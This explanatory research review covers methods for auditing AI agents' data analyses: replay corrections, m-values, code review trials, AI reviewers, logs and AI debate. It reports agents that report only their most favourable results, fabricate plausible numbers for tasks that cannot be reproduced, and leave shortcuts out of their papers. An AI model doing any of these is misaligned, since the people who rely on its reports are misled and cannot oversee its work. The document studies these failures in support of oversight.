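If the saved-lists result, with p = 0.03, had the same multiplier, its corrected p-value would be 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073, and it would no longer be significant. Here is how the correction would change with the agent's behavior, again for a reported p-value of 0.03:

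| Chosen again in favorable subsamples | Chosen again in other subsamples | λ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 16% | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 1% | 18 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0% | 33 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent reports the analysis only when it looks at least this good, so a low p-value provides no evidence.

### What the correction assumes

The reported p-value has to be one that would be valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance, so replay can't correct a coding error or an understated margin of error. The agent also has to describe its analysis accurately, because the matching relies on those descriptions. The sampled units have to be independent, which rules out time series such as monthly sales. Answers from people in the same country aren't independent, so for the immigration data the researchers drew whole countries, 16 of the 46 at a time.

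The agent must also select in a similar way on small and large datasets, which is harder to check. An effect might stand out among 2,000 people and influence the agent's choice, but be hard to see among 200. More reruns wouldn't reveal this, since they all use small subsamples. The correction also works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. A prompt like "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis every time.

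Replay covers only the agent's part of the search. If a manager reads the first result and writes "try again without the trial accounts", that request is also part of the search, but it can't be replayed because the manager has already seen the result.

### How well it works

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program tested six outcomes with no effect, and reported the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. This rule has a false positive rate of 22%. With 100 reruns per pile, the correction reduced the rate to 4.2% and led to the same decision as the exact answer in 98% of cases.

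With GPT-6-Luna as the analyst, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials, using 640 reruns per trial. In the datasets from published experiments, it reduced them from 97% to 5.9%. The median multiplier in the simulated trials was 19. But the corrected p-values were often very imprecise. In 19 of the 99 usable trials, no copy chose the original analysis again, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correction and treated the result as not significant.

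A test that never found anything would also have few false positives, so the researchers added a real effect on employment to new simulated trials:

| True increase in employment | Test planned in advance | Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 68% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 98% | 88% |

The table shows how often each method gave a significant result. The agent's own p-value was significant every time, but it had also been significant almost every time when there was no effect.

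How strongly an agent selects also depends on the task. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna had a multiplier of 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 and usually refused to lead with the most striking result, even though the prompt asked it to. But it reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a model will avoid selection on others.

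A methods review would probably not have caught the problem. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed GPT-6-Luna's minimum-wage analyses, with access to the code but not the results, and judged 98.5% of them sound.

### Planning ahead or holding data back

With preregistration, the analyst writes and dates a complete analysis plan before seeing the data, so no correction is needed. This requires no reruns, and the planned test in the table above found the smaller effect most often. However, that test measured employment at 12 months, the one outcome the program directly changed. A planned test of self-rated health would have found nothing, because the program didn't affect it.

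A plan that fixes only some of the choices in an analysis may not be enough. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed when they all had to use the same measures. It is also hard to guarantee that a language model hasn't seen the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its minimum-wage reruns, although the prompt hadn't named them. If an agent writes the plan for a well-known dataset, its training data may already show which analysis works.

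Another option is to let the agent search freely in one part of the data, then run its saved program once on a part it has never seen. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data restricts the agent's flexibility, but their results support splitting, because GPT-6-Luna's programs had a normal false-positive rate on new data.

The main cost is a smaller sample. The researchers could simulate 2,000 new participants, while a company may have only the original 2,000. If it holds back half of them, a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full sample has only about a 51% chance in the held-back half. That is close to the 49% for the replay correction, which needed 240 reruns per trial. (The comparison is rough, because the 51% assumes that the agent picked the right outcome.)

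A company that gains new customers every month can avoid this drawback by waiting, then testing the agent's program once on the new customers. For most business questions, this is probably a better first choice than replay. The test works only once, because if the agent sees a disappointing result and searches again, the new customers have become part of the search.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which describes how results vary when different analysts use the same data, whereas a p-value describes how results would vary if someone collected new data and repeated the same analysis. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares of a set of defensible analyses: the share with results at least as low as the reported one, and the share with results at least as high.

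They build the set of analyses with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents take each role, and each agent tries 100 specifications.
3. The software logs every specification, including those the agent decides not to report.
4. AI reviewers remove the specifications with serious errors.

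For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of about 6,000 specifications and cost about $100. Anyone can compare any number of reported results with this same set. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. So the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did, and a single report's margin of error includes none of the uncertainty from that choice.

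Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 estimates from 42 human teams. Of these estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random draws from the agents' specifications. The share was 40% among the teams' statistically significant estimates and 16.7% among the agents' statistically significant estimates.

The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is possible, but the teams had less reason than usual to search for significant results, since their co-authorship didn't depend on what they found. About 20% of the human estimates used types of models that the agents hadn't tried, so some may look extreme only because people and agents chose different models. The comparison also used each estimate divided by its standard error, so an ordinary estimate could look extreme if a team had understated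 the standard error.

The m-value also depends on which agents are in the comparison set. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views makes extreme negative estimates more common in the set, so they look less unusual. Using a different agent to build the set changed few results. For 93% of the human estimates, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was above or below 0.05. Much of that agreement is unsurprising, because a set that put every m-value above 0.05 would have agreed with the original on 86.5%.

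Newer models may need a different way to produce varied analyses. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original model, agents with opposing beliefs again reported opposing results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. If assigned beliefs no longer make the agents' analyses vary, the set of analyses may be narrower and make ordinary results look extreme.

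A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had a multiplier of 2.42, which is clear evidence of selection. But about 12% of the 811 analyses in a new comparison set gave results at least as negative, so its m-value was an unremarkable 0.23.

### Mapping the choices

A rater can't learn from either number which choices produced the differences. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that finds these choices in a collection of finished analyses. The tool uses language models to extract each decision from the code and link it to the written report. It then groups decisions into "forks", points where an analyst had to choose between alternatives. Two options count as alternatives only if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

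The researchers applied the tool to 204 AI and 19 human analyses of whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It found 3,946 decisions and 317 forks, but only 17 of the forks were both common and contested. Analysts' verdicts varied most with how they calculated standard errors, although this was only a correlation, because analysts who differ on one choice often differ on others.

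Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones from the written reports alone. A rater who reads only the report may therefore not know that there was a choice to question.

The tool deliberately hides how each option would shift the result, so people have to judge the options on their merits. That could prevent the selection seen in the agents in the immigration study, which looked harder for problems when a result was unwelcome. But no one has tested whether the map helps people judge analyses better. When the researchers repeated the grouping on identical input, the map had between 281 and 317 forks, though the commonly used forks were stable.

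| Method | Cost | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Time to write a complete plan | Which analysis is best, before seeing the data |
| Held-out data | A smaller sample, or a wait for new data | How much data to hold back |
| Replay correction | Hundreds or thousands of agent reruns per result | Whether its assumptions are reasonable |
| Agentic Bootstrap | About $100 for the immigration question | Which analyses belong in the comparison, and whether an unusual result is wrong |
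| ForkSCOPE | $804 for 223 existing analyses | Which choices are acceptable |

The Agentic Bootstrap dollar figure includes the cost of producing the analyses, but ForkSCOPE's does not. If each rerun cost $1.68, the cost of a run in the study by Miao and colleagues, the 240 to 640 reruns in the simulated trials would cost about $400 to $1,100 per result.

### A corrected p-value can still support a false claim

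None of these methods removes confounding. In the saved-lists example, heavy use explained the whole gap in cancellations. If the company had 10,000 customers and the same percentages, the gap between 5% and 10% would have a p-value of about 3 in a trillion. Multiplying that by 19 to correct for the search would give about 5 in 100 billion, but the claim that saved lists cut cancellations would still be false.

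A preregistered comparison of the two cancellation rates would find the same gap. A test on held-out customers would too, because the heavy users among them also save more lists and cancel less.

The m-value could even count against the right analysis. Suppose 35 of 36 specifications ignore customers' app usage and find a large effect, while one correctly adjusts for it and finds none. The correct result is then the most extreme in the set, with an m-value of 2 × 1/36, or about 0.06, and the wrong ones look typical. ForkSCOPE could show that one analyst had adjusted for usage, but a person would still have to recognize that this was correct.

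The immigration finding has a similar weakness. Its corrected p-value of 0.030 is evidence that support for the unemployed is lower in countries with more immigrants. Those countries also differ from the others in their labor markets, histories and welfare systems, so a rater can't tell from the corrected p-value whether immigration is the reason.

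## Checking with code, logs and an AI assistant

The replay correction and the m-value can't reveal that an agent merged two files wrongly or counted the wrong customers. Someone might notice these errors by reading the code, and an AI assistant could help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomized trial with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026).

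The trial took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The organizers randomly formed 103 teams, usually of three people, and gave each team a published social science article with its data and code. Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 had to let it lead. Members of the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. They uploaded the files and followed ChatGPT's guidance.

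Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the article's results, look for coding errors, and run up to two new checks of its conclusions. The researchers called an error "major" if it could in theory affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a main variable.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
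| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good new check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

ChatGPT did not measurably improve the AI-assisted teams' performance on any task. There was little room for improvement in reproducing results, because 94% of the teams without AI succeeded. The organizers had picked results that they could reproduce themselves with small changes, such as correcting file paths. There was much more room for improvement in finding errors, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. After adjustment for differences such as team size and experience, the gap was 1.02 errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74).

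### Why might an assistant make people miss errors?

AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, which could be due to chance, but the assistant may have drawn their attention to small problems. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people with an assistant may have left some of the responsibility to it, while skilled coders without one may have tried harder to prove themselves. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

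In later group interviews, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup, at least for reproducing the results. Participants also said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files, and kept the conceptual work for themselves. They already knew the trial's main results when they gave these accounts, which may have influenced what they said.

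The gap in major errors is also less solid than it first looks. A few teams found many errors while others found none, and teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata did better than every other group. The share of known errors that teams missed was only 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of false errors that teams reported didn't clearly differ either. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

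More worryingly, teams across the three groups missed an average of 85% of the known errors. The differences between the groups imply that even the teams without AI missed nearly 80%, although they had the code, the data and most of a working day. A reviewer with the code can find a wrong merge, but only by looking at the right line and realizing what it does.

### What agents can reproduce now

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. These models are now more than two years old, and by June 2026 AI had become much better at reproducing results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the anonymized data and code of 54 articles. The agents had to complete 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient, without human help.

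Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the articles. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 36% of the articles. Much of the difference came from untidy code, because many authors had left out required packages or written file paths that existed only on their own computers. Claude Code repaired every such problem, while Codex produced no answer for 18% of the tasks.

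These rates don't show how much of social science is reproducible, because the researchers had already reproduced most of the benchmark's results three times by hand. But the results in the 2024 trial had also passed such a check, and the AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of them. The improvement is clear, but its size is uncertain because the articles were different.

Reproducing a result is also much easier than checking whether it is right, because an agent that reruns faulty code will repeat the code's mistakes. A fairer comparison with the trial's error-finding task would be to plant such mistakes in the code and count how many the agents find.

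### Results for data that didn't exist

Ten of the 221 tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the right answer for those was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the tasks in three ways. In the first, the agents got only the data and code. In the second, they also got the published article. In the third, they got the article and a prompt with instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select results close to the published ones.

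| Correct answers | Data and code only | With the article | With the article and the confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

With the confirmatory prompt, both agents used numbers from the article to fabricate plausible results for some of the impossible tasks. Only ten tasks were impossible, so this problem doesn't show in the overall scores. Codex even scored 12 points higher overall than in the first setup, mainly because it gave up less often when the code failed.

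The confirmatory prompt, which the researchers blame for the lower scores, explains only Codex's drop. Seeing the expected number in the article was enough to lower Claude Code's score, which had already dropped to 63.3% with an ordinary prompt and didn't fall further with the confirmatory one. Each percentage for the impossible tasks comes from 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs), so 63.3% and 70% are 19 and 21 correct answers, which is no real difference.

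Someone who uses an agent to audit a report should therefore give it the data and code first and hold back the report's numbers. In the saved-lists example, the agent would calculate the two cancellation rates before seeing the reported 5% and 10%. Holding back the numbers would have lowered Claude Code's overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

### AI reviewers and human reviewers on the same papers

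An AI system can also criticize an analysis, not just rerun it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were those the journals had received. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which worked as agents and could open the same manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code.

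The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists who knew the subject spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, how important it was, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and the weakest human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0 to 2) | Correct, important and well supported |
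|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Weakest human | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human.

However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained about nine on average and one contained 72. This cap probably helped the AI reviewers on these measures, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out typos and small requests, which lower a human reviewer's average. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a handicap. The scientists could probably also tell which reviews were AI-generated, because those had a distinctive format, with a claim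 followed by quotations.

The scientists' judgments were an imperfect standard. Two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they called most criticisms correct. So even experts often disagree about which objections to a paper are wrong, as did the experts who reviewed the immigration analyses.

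### Do three AI reviewers count as three opinions?

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. They then used an AI judge, which they had tested against hand-labeled examples, to identify pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. These matches made up 21.0% of the pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of the pairs from two people.

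Part of that gap arises because the human reviews made more criticisms. If two reviewers each make the same 4 points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they each make the same 9 points, only 9 of 81 pairs match, or 11%. Multiplying the overlap by the average number of criticisms per review roughly corrects for this, giving about 0.9 matches for each AI criticism (0.21 × 4.2) and 0.3 for each human one (0.031 × 8.8). After this correction, the AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as the human reviewers did, instead of seven times.

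The AI reviewers still repeated one another a lot, even though the three models came from different companies. One AI reviewer made 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, and all three together made 46%. If every point had been equally easy to find and the AI reviewers had worked independently, three of them would have made 61% (1 − 0.73³). A company that has three AI models check a report shouldn't count their agreement as three independent confirmations.

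Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of those to be correct, though somewhat less important than the rest.

In their comments, the scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and said they rarely do this themselves because it takes so long.

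The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer had objected to something that is normal in the field. In another 37, the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality study hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the study included an equation for that correction. A rater can check for this second kind of error quickly by searching the paper, but a rater who doesn't know the field will find it harder to dismiss an objection that ignores the field's norms.

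### Students and AI reviewers on time-series projects

Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, looked more closely at data analysis, using 72 group projects from a graduate time series course at the University of Michigan. The projects modeled processes that nobody observes directly, such as the spread of a disease, which has to be inferred from reported cases. About five students with access to the code reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects with four sets of instructions.

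Each version of the AI reviewer raised only 32–36% of the issues in the human reviews. Many of the AI's other findings were errors in code that ran without any warning. One project's model counted people who had recovered as new infections. Students on another project tested their model on simulated data instead of the real data, which made the reported fit meaningless. Other projects loaded their data in reverse order or assumed 365 trading days in a year, when there are about 252. The student reviewers could have opened the same files, so access to the code was not enough for them to find these errors.

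The researchers then sorted the 271 human-raised issues that all four versions had missed:

| Type of issue | Share of the missed issues |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 29% |
| Statistical and scientific interpretation | 28% |
| Presentation and charts | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 6% |

The 77 issues of interpretation matter most for a rater of causal and statistical claims. In one example, the authors rejected a hypothesis and then drew a positive conclusion from the same p-value. An AI reviewer could accept that conclusion even after checking every line of code.

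The 28% is the share of the missed issues that concerned interpretation. It isn't a miss rate, because the AI reviewers may have caught many other issues of the same kind. AI agents did the matching and sorting. When the researchers checked the matches between AI and human criticisms, they found 75% clearly right and 7% wrong. They individually verified only some of the AI-only findings, so some of the "bugs" may be false alarms.

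The instructions changed what the AI reviewer looked for more than how many of the human reviewers' issues it found. In the 16 projects from 2021, the version without a checklist never objected that a project had not compared its model with a simpler one. A version with a checklist raised this objection in about 13 of them. But the versions with checklists focused less on errors in the data and code. Separate reviews of the code and the method may therefore work better than one prompt covering both.

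### What the records reveal that the paper leaves out

Someone has to read an agent's logs to find the analyses it tried and dropped. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what logs add when checking two "AI scientist" systems, which run machine learning experiments and write papers about them on their own.

The researchers invented a task that the systems couldn't have seen before, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of colored shapes. In some runs, the researchers secretly made 30% of the answers in the final test data wrong, so that a program that applied the rule perfectly would score about 70%. In one of these runs, Agent Laboratory reported 71%. Its code showed that it had tested its program on only part of the data, which makes a lucky score more likely, but its paper didn't mention this.

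In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset. According to the log, it did this to speed up the work, and again the paper left this out. The reported score of 66% was below the 70% limit, so even a reader who knew about the wrong answers would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems chose which experiment to report. They took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their final test scores, so the one that did best in development now had the worst final score. Both systems tended to pick experiments with high final scores even when their development results were poor. The final test is supposed to be a fair check on a program chosen beforehand, so choosing the program by its final score has the same effect as running 36 specifications and reporting the lowest p-value.

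The researchers then had an auditor classify papers as flawed or not. In the 2025 version of the study, the auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the study, in which the figures were 53.7% and 81.5%.

If half of the papers were flawed, the auditor's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate equals twice its accuracy, minus 100%. Using the later figures, that difference is about 7 percentage points from the paper alone and 63 with the records. So the auditor could barely tell flawed papers from sound ones without the records of how the systems had produced them.

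But the auditor was a language model, so these figures don't show how well people would do. A model can read a long log in minutes, while a person may skim it or give up. The trial with 103 teams suggests that people miss most errors even when they have a whole day and only the code and data to inspect. The auditor was also looking for particular kinds of flaw that the researchers had defined in advance, so its task was easier than that of a rater who doesn't know what went wrong.

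### When experts could tell from the paper

The right reader can see some selection without logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

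Both agents' papers got a clear rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The first was about the "personas" that language models take on. David Africa, one of the original authors, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices" and that its five main personality traits looked hand-picked.

The second paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on this question, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A careful reader can often spot a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence in this way without knowing how many analyses the agent ran.

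These reviewers had two advantages that most raters lack. They had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which choices needed a justification. The agents had also been fairly open, and when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. If an agent had left its failed attempts out of the paper, the reviewers would have had much less to notice. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and none of the papers was sound, so there was no way to test whether they would have raised false alarms.

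The agents' own AI reviews had raised many of the same objections. One objection was that failing with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that nothing better existed. But the reviews listed serious flaws like this alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A rater who uses an AI reviewer could run into the same problem, so it may help to ask which single objection would overturn the conclusion. The AI reviews also never recommended acceptance, so it isn't clear that the AI reviewers could have recognized a good paper.

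### Can people follow an AI's reasoning?

Besides commands and results, logs often include the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. A rater might hope to learn from this reasoning why an agent chose one analysis over another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people are very bad at one part of this task.

The researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple school math problems. To find out which sentences mattered, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next step again. If the new step had a different meaning, the original step had depended on the deleted sentence.

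80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. In every question, they saw a step and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the one sentence that the step depended on. They also saw how the step would have changed without that sentence. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. People with technical backgrounds or more experience with AI did no better, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

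Agreement between participants wasn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but the most popular choice was right on only 40% of those questions.

One example shows why the task is so difficult. In a problem about someone who runs 60-meter sprints, the step to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," without which the model would have started its next step differently. The more obvious choice is an earlier sentence in which the model repeated that each sprint is 60 m, but the model probably didn't need it because it could still read the distance in the original problem.

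In this example, deleting the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the model may well have reached the same answer anyway. A rater usually cares less about the wording of the next step than about whether the agent dropped an analysis because of its result, which Levy and colleagues didn't test. Their test was also limited to two open models from 2025 and to problems with only one right answer. People did better with DeepSeek-R1's texts (38%) than with Qwen3's (21%), so the difficulty depends on the model.

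Even so, the result is a good reason to treat an agent's explanations differently from the record of what it did. A rater can count the regressions in the log and find that there were 36 when the report mentions one. But if the agent also wrote in the log that it chose that regression for its "theoretical relevance", the rater has no evidence for this except the agent's own statement, as with GPT-6-Luna's misleading "breadth check" remark.

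A rater with limited time would therefore probably find a list of every analysis the agent ran, with the time and result of each, the most useful part of a log. Software can extract this list from the commands, so nobody has to rely on the agent's summary. The list still wouldn't replace a plan made in advance, new data or reruns.

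## Letting two AI systems argue before a human judge

A rater who struggles with an agent's code and logs could have a second AI system attack the report. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. In a consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. Consultancy resembles asking an agent to defend its own report, so researchers often use it as the baseline.

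*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. The systems take turns making statements, a human judge picks a winner, and each system learns to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Debate could help with data analyses because checking a flaw takes less skill than finding it. Most of the marketing managers who read about sales peaks never thought of holidays. If an opposing AI had mentioned Christmas, they could have checked whether the peaks fell around then.

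### An objection the judge can check

In an invented example, a delivery company offers its 1,000 drivers a safety course. One AI system argues that the course halves accidents, because 4% of the drivers who took it had an accident in the following year, compared with 8% of the others. A second system argues that the data don't show this. It points out that few night drivers could attend the course and that night driving is more dangerous. It asks the judge to compare drivers on the same shift:

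| | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 3 of 150 had an accident (2%) | 4 of 200 had an accident (2%) |
| Night shift | 5 of 50 had an accident (10%) | 60 of 600 had an accident (10%) |
| All drivers | 8 of 200 had an accident (4%) | 64 of 800 had an accident (8%) |

The first system replies that the two groups were the same age and drove similar vans, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection. The judge can see from the table that the course made no difference on either shift. If the shifts had nothing to do with the gap, trained drivers would have had fewer accidents on both shifts, and the objection would have failed.

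The judge still has to check that the numbers come from the company's records, since a debater could invent them. An opponent may also miss a confounder because nobody recorded it, so a claim that goes unrefuted can still be false.

### An exchange the judge can't check

Suppose instead that the company introduced the course at ten depots, at different times. The first system compared each depot with itself over time, adjusted for company-wide changes, and found a drop in accidents with p = 0.02. The second replies that this method can mislead if the course works better at some depots than at others, and that ten depots are too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable. The first answers that the effect hardly varied between depots and that the correction the second prefers is too strict for so few depots.

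Any of these points could matter in a real analysis. A judge who doesn't know the methods can't tell which of them changes the conclusion here, and may side with the system that sounds more certain. Further rounds would probably only add similar points.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which even an honest debater can only guess where the opponent's false step is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but have nothing specific to show the judge.

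*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule to deal with this and illustrates it with an AI agent that does social science research. Suppose the agent defends a modeling assumption by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it, and both sides agree that a majority would be enough. If at most half the papers support the assumption, the agent must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). An opponent who randomly picks one of the papers the agent counted as supportive therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one that isn't. After ten independent picks, the chance of finding none is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

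If the two sides then have to break down the claim about that paper in the same way, the chance of reaching a false claim falls to 1/16, and the opponent needs 47 attempts to be 95% sure of finding one, which is still manageable. But if the agent claims support from only 50 of 99 papers, one false claim overturns the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the proposed rule, the opponent wins by showing that the argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

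The proof assumes the human judges each small claim correctly, but whether raters can do this is in doubt. The rule could also exclude a lot of sound data analysis, because a causal conclusion often needs every step to hold, from merging the files correctly to ruling out each important confounder. With 50 such steps, it is as fragile as the argument that needs all 50 papers.

### People judging claims about COVID-19

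In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which debates of only one or two turns didn't significantly improve accuracy.

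In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges said whether a claim was true (for example, that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones), went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The AI systems had reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The researchers analyzed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

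| Correct answers, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Among mainstream judges, it finished 15 points ahead of consultancy, but the lead was that large only because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, 61% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of skeptics. Among skeptics, debate's lead of about 5 points over consultancy could be due to chance.

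The two groups were almost equally accurate before they got any help, so their general views on COVID-19 gave them little guidance on these specific claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of overcoming prejudice than it appears to be.

Judges were overconfident under both methods, though less so after debate. The researchers scored the judges' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying "50% sure" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

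### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants in total and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, they chose between two specific statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

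Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. After the debate, the judges were only about 8 percentage points better than guessing.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When confident judges got more weight in a group vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

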